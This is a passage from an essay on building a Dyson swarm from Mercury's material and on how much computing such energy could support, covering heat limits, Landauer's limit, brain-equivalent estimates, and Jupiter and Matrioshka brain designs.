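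Builders could probably shorten the early stages by putting the first solar panels on Mercury's surface instead of launching them into orbit. Mercury intercepts about 170,000 TW of sunlight, almost exactly as much as Earth, because the stronger sunlight there makes up for its smaller size. Panels spread over its surface could supply tens of thousands of terawatts before any orbiting collectors were needed. In the simplified schedule, orbiting collectors take almost 20 years to supply that much.

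### Launch rate and heat

Towards the end, the obstacles are physical. If nearly all of Mercury left within four years, the launchers would have to lift 2.6 trillion tonnes every second, nearly 300 times what the world's coal mines produce in a year. The planet's surface would sink by more than half a kilometre a day. If each launcher threw 10 million tonnes a year, as the lunar one would, Mercury would need one for every nine square metres of its surface.

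Heat is a more serious problem. The blogger thequantummilkman calculates in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that if the Sun's whole output ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin. Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule never requires that much power, but if nine-tenths of the energy they use became heat on the planet during those last four years, the surface would reach about 13,000 kelvin, more than twice as hot as the Sun's surface.

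Machines have to stay solid, so the temperature they can withstand limits how much power they can use. The table applies thequantummilkman's method to Mercury's present surface area. The third column assumes, as the post does, that the launchers waste as much energy as they put into lifting. The last column assumes nine times as much waste, which is close to Armstrong and Sandberg's figure if all the processing happens on Mercury.

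| Surface temperature | What happens near it | Years, half the energy becomes heat | Years, nine-tenths becomes heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Iron stays solid | 13,000 | 120,000 |
| 2,000 K | Iron and most rock melt | 840 | 7,600 |
| 3,000 K | Iron and rock boil | 170 | 1,500 |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant materials melt | 52 | 470 |

The planet's surface would shrink as the work went on, making these times about two-thirds longer. Storing the heat inside Mercury would not help for long, because the Sun's full output would warm the whole planet by about two degrees a second. The 31-year schedule therefore would not work as written. Refining the material in space would remove most of the heat, but even then the launchers would have to be extremely efficient or survive in molten rock.

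A much better solution is to use less of the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated their figure of 3.9 kilograms per square metre by dividing the available material by the area, so it doesn't show how much a collector needs. Iron foil a thousandth of a millimetre thick weighs 8 grams per square metre. A shell of this foil around the Sun at Mercury's distance would have 0.1% of Mercury's mass, or about a third of Ceres's. If half of the rock were waste, miners could lift what they needed in about 45 years without heating the surface above 1,000 kelvin. Frames, engines and transmitters would increase the mass, perhaps several times over.

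Asteroids would also be easier to cool. A body's binding energy rises with the fifth power of its radius, while the area that radiates heat rises only with the square, so many small bodies can shed heat much faster than one large one. Thequantummilkman suggests starting on Mercury and moving to the asteroids once the planet is too hot. Asteroids receive much less sunlight, but an existing swarm could send them power.

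### Untested steps

Nobody has built a factory that makes all its own parts from raw materials, even on Earth, where air, water and spare parts are close by. Armstrong and Sandberg assume such machines are possible. They reason that living things copy themselves and that people have usually managed to copy what nature does. They also cite NASA's design for a lunar factory, which they think later engineers should be able to improve on. This is a reasonable argument that self-copying machines can exist, but it gives little indication of how fast a set of mines, refineries and chip plants could reproduce on Mercury.

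Incomplete closure would make the project unworkable at this scale. If 4% of the swarm's mass had to come from elsewhere, the imports would have almost a tenth of the Moon's mass. Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that half of Mercury becomes collectors, which leaves only two kilograms of rock for each kilogram of product. NASA's figures for lunar soil suggest that a factory working at that ratio could be at most 90% closed. The ratio could be enough for collectors made mostly of iron, but the machines that make them also need rarer elements.

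Mining and refining in a vacuum are almost as uncertain. Refineries on Earth use water and air freely, but a plant on Mercury would have to recover nearly all of its acid, hydrogen and cooling fluid. The ground there reaches about 430°C by day and falls to −180°C at night. The only spacecraft to reach the surface, NASA's Messenger, crashed there in 2015. Armstrong and Sandberg think that a major government could set up a small mining operation on Mercury with today's technology, though at great expense. They admit that the builders might struggle to cool the planet's hot core as they reached it.

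The collectors would then have to avoid one another. Any two circular orbits of the same size around the Sun cross at two points, so the swarm would need many slightly different distances and exact timing. At Mercury's distance, collectors travel at 48 kilometres a second. Two that met at right angles would collide at 68 kilometres a second, and each kilogram would carry as much energy as half a tonne of TNT. A complete swarm of one-square-kilometre collectors would contain about 4 × 10^16 of them. Even if only one in a million failed each year, 42 billion dead collectors would be added to the swarm annually.

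Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that avoiding collisions and shading would require careful coordination, but they do not consider this a major difficulty, because orbit designs have been published and collectors would have plenty of energy for small corrections. This solves the problem for working collectors, but dead ones could not correct their orbits. Very light foil would have another difficulty, because the pressure of sunlight would cancel a tenth to a fifth of the Sun's gravitational pull on it. An operator could steer by tilting the foil, but a collector that lost control would drift out of its assigned orbit.

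### Estimating how hard a project is

Forecasts about advanced AI often include Dyson swarms without working through any of this engineering. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho divide such forecasts into two claims. The first, which they consider quite plausible, is that AI systems will improve very quickly once they can do AI research. The second is that enough of these systems could build almost anything within a few years. They cite Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AI agents to invent things like near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two into the process. People have studied the first claim closely, but Denain and Ho find that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult the technologies would be to develop.

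They propose choosing one technology, defining it exactly, and stating what the AI systems can do, how many there are, how fast they run and what machines they control. The last step is to estimate how much time or what resources those systems would need. They know of only one public example, Binder's fast-copying solar power system.

Denain and Ho also answer several objections. One is that this kind of engineering on paper never works. They reply that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. They concede that they chose successful examples and that the failures might look much worse. Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligent system would do. They reply that it is enough to consider a billion systems as good as the best human experts. If those could build something in a few years, smarter ones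 could too. But smarter systems might still manage a project that the billion could not. Denain and Ho accept this, but think that a negative result would at least show what people disagree about.

The Mercury schedule illustrates the gap they describe. Armstrong and Sandberg define the project and work out the energy, but their five-year delay does not depend on how many workers there are or how fast they think. AI might cut the delay to one year, which would save about 25 years in the simplified schedule, or refining in a vacuum might turn out to take much longer. The schedule also begins with working machinery already on Mercury, so someone would first have to invent it, test it and get it there. Europe and Japan's BepiColombo probe, launched in 2018, is not due to enter orbit around Mercury until November 2026.

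### Sunlight on the Earth

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would block sunlight from reaching the Earth, and the sky would go dark. The Earth would not necessarily freeze, because the swarm, at about 360°C, would radiate as much power in waste heat as the Sun gives off now. The Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, but as infrared radiation, which plants cannot use. Much of it would warm the upper air instead of the ground, so the effect on the climate is hard to predict.

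The Earth would cool if the swarm's owners sent the energy elsewhere, for example by beaming it to the outer solar system. For each 1% of sunlight lost this way, the Earth would cool by about 0.7°C without climate feedbacks and 1.5°C to 2.4°C with them.

A small swarm could avoid most of the shading by staying in the plane of Mercury's orbit, which is tilted seven degrees from the Earth's. It would then cross the face of the Sun, as seen from the Earth, for about a week twice a year. The collectors of a complete swarm would have to turn edge-on whenever they came between the Sun and the Earth, because every orbit around the Sun passes through the Earth's orbital plane. They would need to keep clear an area about 860,000 kilometres across at Mercury's distance, or 0.0014% of the sphere, so the swarm would lose only that share of its output. At the growth rate in Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule,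 however, a swarm would go from covering 1% of the sphere to all of it in less than five years, which would leave little time to agree on such a rule or to rebuild collectors that could not turn.

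## How much computing a planet's matter and energy could support

A Dyson swarm, or a planet covered in solar panels, would supply far more power than people could use for food, heating or travel. Writers who imagine such projects often expect computers to use most of it. The amount of computing this power could support depends on the energy each operation takes, the materials in the computers, and how well the computers can shed heat and exchange signals.

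### Computronium

Computronium is a hypothetical form of matter arranged to do as much computing as physics allows. The word originally described a real computer, CAM-8, which Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed between 1987 and 1993 (Toffoli 2021). In a 1990 magazine article cited in Wiktionary's entry for *computronium*, Toffoli said he thought of CAM-8 as "computronium", a flexible element that could imitate any other. CAM-8 had many small processors, and engineers could in principle keep adding more. It ran cellular automata, which are regular arrays of interacting logic elements that can model physical systems (Landauer 1991).

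Later writers used the word for the best computer that a given amount of matter could make. Leitl (1998) quotes Margolus's prediction that the most powerful computers of the distant future would be large crystals of identical "invertible" elements, which can also run backwards. Such elements could release much less heat than those in ordinary computers.

### The Landauer limit

Erasing information releases heat. A memory could store one bit as the position of a single gas molecule in a box with a partition down the middle, with the molecule on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. To erase the bit, a machine must leave the molecule on the left, wherever it started. The machine can remove the partition and push in a piston from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.

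A gas of one molecule has a pressure of kT/V, where T is the absolute temperature, V is the volume and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If the piston moves slowly, halving the volume from V₀ takes work of

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from V₀/2 to V₀, = kT ln 2.

The molecule ends with the same energy as before, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. The result is the Landauer limit, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer. It is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, it is a hundred times smaller.

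The limit applies only to erasing information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information and must release heat. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. For example, a circuit that adds two numbers can output the sum along with one of the numbers. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) reports a proof that any computation can run reversibly with somewhat more memory and time.

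Even a reversible computer would have to erase some bits. Correcting an error turns several possible faulty states into one correct state, which loses information. A computer that observes the outside world also fills its memory with records that it cannot always undo.

Reversible computing also saves the most energy when it runs slowly. Sandberg's later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, assumes that power falls with the square of speed, so a machine at 3% of full speed uses a thousandth of the power. Each operation then uses about a thirtieth of the energy, but doing the same work in the same time takes about 30 times as much hardware. Nobody has yet built a reversible computer that competes with ordinary chips.

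### How far chips are from the limit

According to Binder, a current server with eight AI chips can do about 30 petaFLOP/s (30 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second) with 8-bit numbers on 12 kilowatts, which implies 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. By Nvidia's specifications, its 2026 Rubin chips need only around 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, not counting the rest of the server.

The server uses about 140 million times as much energy per operation as the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. The possible improvement is smaller than that, because one multiplication involves hundreds of logic gates. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the server uses about 140,000 times the minimum energy.

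Ordinary silicon chips will probably never close most of that gap, because they must charge and discharge their wires and need strong enough signals to avoid errors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that such chips could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, some 200 times better than chips at the time. Newer chips have achieved a small part of that improvement. If a factor of about 100 remains, the computing these chips do per joule could double fewer than seven more times.

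### Brain equivalents on Earth

If all 6,000 TW of potential solar power from the Earth's land went to servers that draw 12 kilowatts, it could run

6 × 10¹⁵ watts / 12,000 watts = 5 × 10¹¹ servers,

or one for every 300 square metres of land. Together they would do 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations a second.

Binder's figure for matching a human brain, 10¹⁵ operations a second (1 petaFLOP/s), comes from a 2020 publication by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. At that rate, each server could run 30 brain equivalents at 400 watts each, and the Earth could support 15 trillion brain equivalents. The table shows how this total varies across the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's plausible range, and also includes a Dyson swarm that turns a third of the Sun's output into electricity.

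| Operations per second to match a brain | Brain equivalents, 6,000 TW | Per person alive today | Brain equivalents, Dyson swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1,500 trillion | 180,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10¹⁵ (central estimate) | 15 trillion | 1,800 | 3 × 10²³ |
| 10¹⁷ | 150 billion | 18 | 3 × 10²¹ |

These totals leave out cooling and all other industry, including the factories that would replace worn-out servers. Storing and transmitting the power would reduce the 6,000 TW to about 4,000. If cooling then used a fifth as much power as the servers, the central estimate would fall to about 8 trillion. AI programs also rarely use a chip's full speed, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

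Better chips could outweigh all these losses. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would raise the 15 trillion brain equivalents to 1,500 trillion. But a brain equivalent measures only arithmetic, and a mind would also need the right software.

### Does matter or energy run out first?

An eight-chip server weighs about 140 kilograms, so 5 × 10¹¹ of them would weigh 70 billion tonnes. The amounts per server in the next table are rough assumptions.

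| Material | Per server | All servers (tonnes) | Supply for comparison (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined silicon | 1 kg | 500 million | about 8 × 10¹⁸ in the Earth's crust |
| Iron | 80 kg | 40 billion | 87 billion in reserves |
| Copper | 20 kg | 10 billion | 980 million in reserves |
| Gold | 1 gram | 500,000 | about 220,000 mined so far |

There would be enough silicon, but known copper reserves would supply only a tenth of the servers, and the solar power system would also need billions of tonnes of copper. Designers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, and a lighter design could reduce the casing, circuit boards and cooling equipment that make up much of a server's weight. On Earth, the energy supply would therefore limit computing long before the crust ran out of suitable atoms, although today's servers would exhaust the copper reserves before reaching that energy limit.

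Turning silicon into chips would be harder than finding it. If each server contains a tenth of a square metre of chips, including memory, all the servers would need 50,000 square kilometres of chips, about the area of Slovakia. The chip industry uses roughly 8 square kilometres of silicon wafers a year. Its output would have to double about 12 times to make that many chips, while energy supply would have to double 8.3 times.

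Around the Sun, by contrast, matter could run out before energy. A third of the Sun's output could run about 10²² of these servers. Without solar collectors, they would weigh 1.5 × 10²⁴ kilograms, or four and a half times as much as Mercury. They would also need more than 20 times as much copper as all the planets contain, if copper is as common among the planets' heavier elements as it is among the Sun's. A swarm built from Mercury alone could use that much power only if its computers and collectors together weighed less than about 2.6 kilograms per kilowatt, compared with nearly 12 for today's server alone.

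The planets contain enough matter to store far more minds than the Sun's energy could run. *Pigs in Cyberspace*, an essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec, estimates that 10¹⁵ bits would be enough to record a human brain, or 10¹⁸ with a body and its surroundings. Sandberg cites a design for molecular memory that uses about 10 atoms per bit. At that density, and with 10¹⁵ bits per brain, Mercury's atoms could hold more than 10³² recorded brains. That is more than ten million times as many as the swarm could run, even with the lowest estimate in the table.

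### Handmer's silicon wafers

Leaving out almost everything except silicon would make a computer in space lighter. In his interview with Patel, Handmer imagines one made from a solar cell with "a bit of computronium in the middle", on the same wafer. It would need no battery because it would always be in sunlight. It would steer with sunlight, using liquid-crystal panels to adjust its angle, and communicate with other wafers by laser. Handmer thinks a square metre of silicon as thick as a sheet of paper could simulate one human brain, given slightly better software.

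His estimate of the area is reasonable if Carlsmith's central figure is right. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a square metre of solar cells with 22% efficiency supplies 300 watts. A brain equivalent needs 400 watts on Binder's server, so each mind would need about 1.3 square metres of cells. At the top of Carlsmith's range, each would need more than 130 square metres.

A silicon wafer 0.1 millimetres thick weighs about 230 grams per square metre, or 0.8 kilograms per kilowatt. A complete sphere of these wafers at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have a fifth of Mercury's mass. If silicon makes up a tenth of Mercury's mass, the sphere would need twice as much silicon as the planet contains. Handmer says that a solar cell needs only about 0.02 millimetres of silicon, and at that thickness the sphere would use 40% of Mercury's silicon.

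Putting the computer in the middle would not work, because a sheet this thin carries heat badly. The distance heat travels along the sheet before it radiates away is roughly

√(κd/h),

where κ is the conductivity of silicon (about 130 watts per metre per kelvin), d is the thickness and h is the extra heat radiated for each degree of warming (about 15 watts per square metre). This comes to 3 centimetres. A chip in the middle would be far too hot while most of the sheet did little to cool it. Designers would have to scatter small chips across the whole wafer, which would cost only a few nanoseconds in signal delay.

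Handmer adds that the wafers could fly closer to the Sun for more power, until they get too hot. Today's chips could not go much closer. A panel that absorbs 90% of the sunlight settles at about 63°C at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and 12% closer it would reach 85°C, where chips slow down.

He also calls the wafers "immortal", which ignores radiation damage. Google assumed 10 millimetres of aluminium shielding in its calculations for orbit. Adding that much shielding to both sides of the chips for one brain equivalent would add about 180 grams, nearly doubling the wafer's weight.

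### Heat and delay in a planet-sized computer

Before Handmer's wafers, enthusiasts had imagined the opposite design, a "Jupiter brain", which is a compact computer the size of a planet. Packing the parts together shortens the wires but makes cooling difficult. A sphere of radius R that releases P watts per cubic metre produces (4/3)πR³P watts of heat, while its surface can radiate at most 4πR²σT⁴, where σ is the constant in the radiator formula. Setting these equal gives the largest radius that the surface alone can cool:

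R = 3σT⁴/P.

At the power density of a human brain, about 14,000 watts per cubic metre, a computer at 85°C could be at most 20 centimetres in radius. The blog post calculates that even with a surface at 3,600 kelvin, where the toughest molecular materials melt, the maximum radius would be only 2 kilometres. Denser, faster machines would produce more heat per unit of volume. Sandberg calculates that a cubic centimetre with 10¹² bits, each erased 10¹⁵ times a second, would release 2.8 million watts at the Landauer limit and vaporise.

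Pumping coolant through the computer helps, but the pipes take up space. In the post's model, a sphere one kilometre in radius running at full speed would have less than 1% of its space left for computing. Reversible computing at 3% of full speed would raise that share to 86%. Without coolant, the same slowdown would allow a thousand times the radius and a billion times the volume, so the computer would do about 30 million times as much computing. The post concludes that a planet-sized computer would have to use reversible computing or consist mostly of storage.

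Sandberg's 1999 paper describes a planet-sized computer called Zeus, a diamond sphere 9,000 kilometres in radius, with 1.8 times the Earth's mass, kept at 4 kelvin. A much larger sphere would crush the diamond at its centre. Zeus could do up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second but could radiate only 10 gigawatts, enough to erase 2.6 × 10³² bits a second. At that speed it could erase only one bit for every 40 million billion operations, which would require computing far more reversible than anything engineers have achieved.

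Uranos, another of Sandberg's examples, is a Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Sandberg assumes that it turns 30% of the Sun's output into useful power but gives this as 3 × 10²⁵ watts. The correct figure is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ watts. That is enough to erase about 3 × 10⁴⁶ bits a second, roughly 10¹⁴ times as many as Zeus.

Spreading a computer over a larger distance increases signal delay. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so parts that must exchange data every nanosecond have to be closer together than that. Sandberg estimates that a mind running at human speed could spread over 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. In Uranos, a signal between two distant parts takes 11 minutes on average. An AI thinking a million times faster than a person would experience that as a wait of about 20 years.

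A swarm would therefore suit many separate minds, or calculations that split into independent parts, much better than one closely connected mind. Sandberg suggests that a large mind could still work as a hierarchy, with fast local parts and slower coordination between them. The human brain does something similar when reflexes act before conscious thought.

### Matrioshka brains

The programmer Robert Bradbury proposed a way to arrange such a swarm in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), a message to an online discussion list. He argued that a solid computer the size of Jupiter would melt if it used a star's full output, and would waste much of its energy pumping coolant. His alternative was a set of computing shells around the star, each made of separate orbiting machines. He called it a Matrioshka brain, after Russian nesting dolls.

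The innermost shell would collect sunlight and run hot. Each shell outside it would run on the waste heat of the one inside and release cooler heat outward. Most messages would travel inward, where distances are shorter. Bradbury suggests a different material for each temperature, from titanium carbide near the star to ordinary silicon and perhaps superconductors further out. A longer paper, *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999), puts the total at about 10²⁶ watts of power and 10²⁶ kilograms of material, which is nearly all the useful building material in a planetary system.

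*M-Brains trump J-Brains* estimates that the nested shells could use 80% to 90% of the star's energy, compared with about 30% for one shell. It also predicts that the shells would have 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ times the thinking capacity of all humanity. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that would take 20 to 200 times as much computing as the swarm in the table, which is close to the improvement that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu think silicon chips could achieve. But the shells near the star would be too hot for silicon.

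Nesting does not help if the computers already work at the Landauer limit. Suppose a star gives off L watts at temperature Tₛ, and a shell at temperature T₁ uses a perfect engine to run its computers. The engine supplies L(1 − T₁/Tₛ) watts of work, and erasing a bit costs kT₁ ln 2, so the shell can erase

(L / k ln 2) × (1/T₁ − 1/Tₛ) bits a second.

A second shell at T₂ receives all L watts as heat and adds (L / k ln 2) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) bit erasures per second. The 1/T₁ terms cancel when the two shells are summed, so the total depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost shell. A single perfectly efficient shell at the outer temperature could erase just as many bits. Nesting helps less efficient computers, which need about the same energy per operation at any temperature and can use each joule several times as it flows outward.

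Making the outer shell colder would raise the limit, but the radiator area needed grows with 1/T⁴. Bradbury's *Reversible computing & MBrains* notes that each cooler layer therefore needs more radiator material. The table shows this for perfect radiators that face outward. In the last column, all the planets' heavier elements, 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms by Sandberg's estimate, are spread over the outermost shell.

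| Outer temperature | Radius (Earth–Sun distances) | Radiator area per kilowatt | Most bits erased per second | Material per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.7 | 2.2 m² | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 200 kg |
| 100 K | 15 | 176 m² | 3.9 × 10⁴⁷ | 2.5 kg |
| 30 K | 172 | 22,000 m² | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 20 grams |
| 6 K | 4,400 | 14.5 million m² | 6.7 × 10⁴⁸ | 0.03 grams |

Cooling the outer shell from 300 to 30 kelvin allows ten times as many erasures but needs 10,000 times the area. Sandberg's formula gives 6 kelvin as the best temperature, which he considers impractical because of the material required and the signal delays. His figure of 1.2 × 10⁵⁰ erasures a second at that temperature must be a mistake, because the Sun's entire output could not power that many even at 3 kelvin.

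Refrigerating the computers would not remove the need for large radiators. A perfect refrigerator that moves heat from a computer at temperature T to a radiator at a higher temperature Tᵣ uses Tᵣ/T − 1 joules of work for each joule it removes. Erasing a bit therefore takes at least kT ln 2 of energy in the computer and kT ln 2 × (Tᵣ/T − 1) in the refrigerator, for a total of kTᵣ ln 2. This minimum depends on the radiator's temperature, however cold the computer is.
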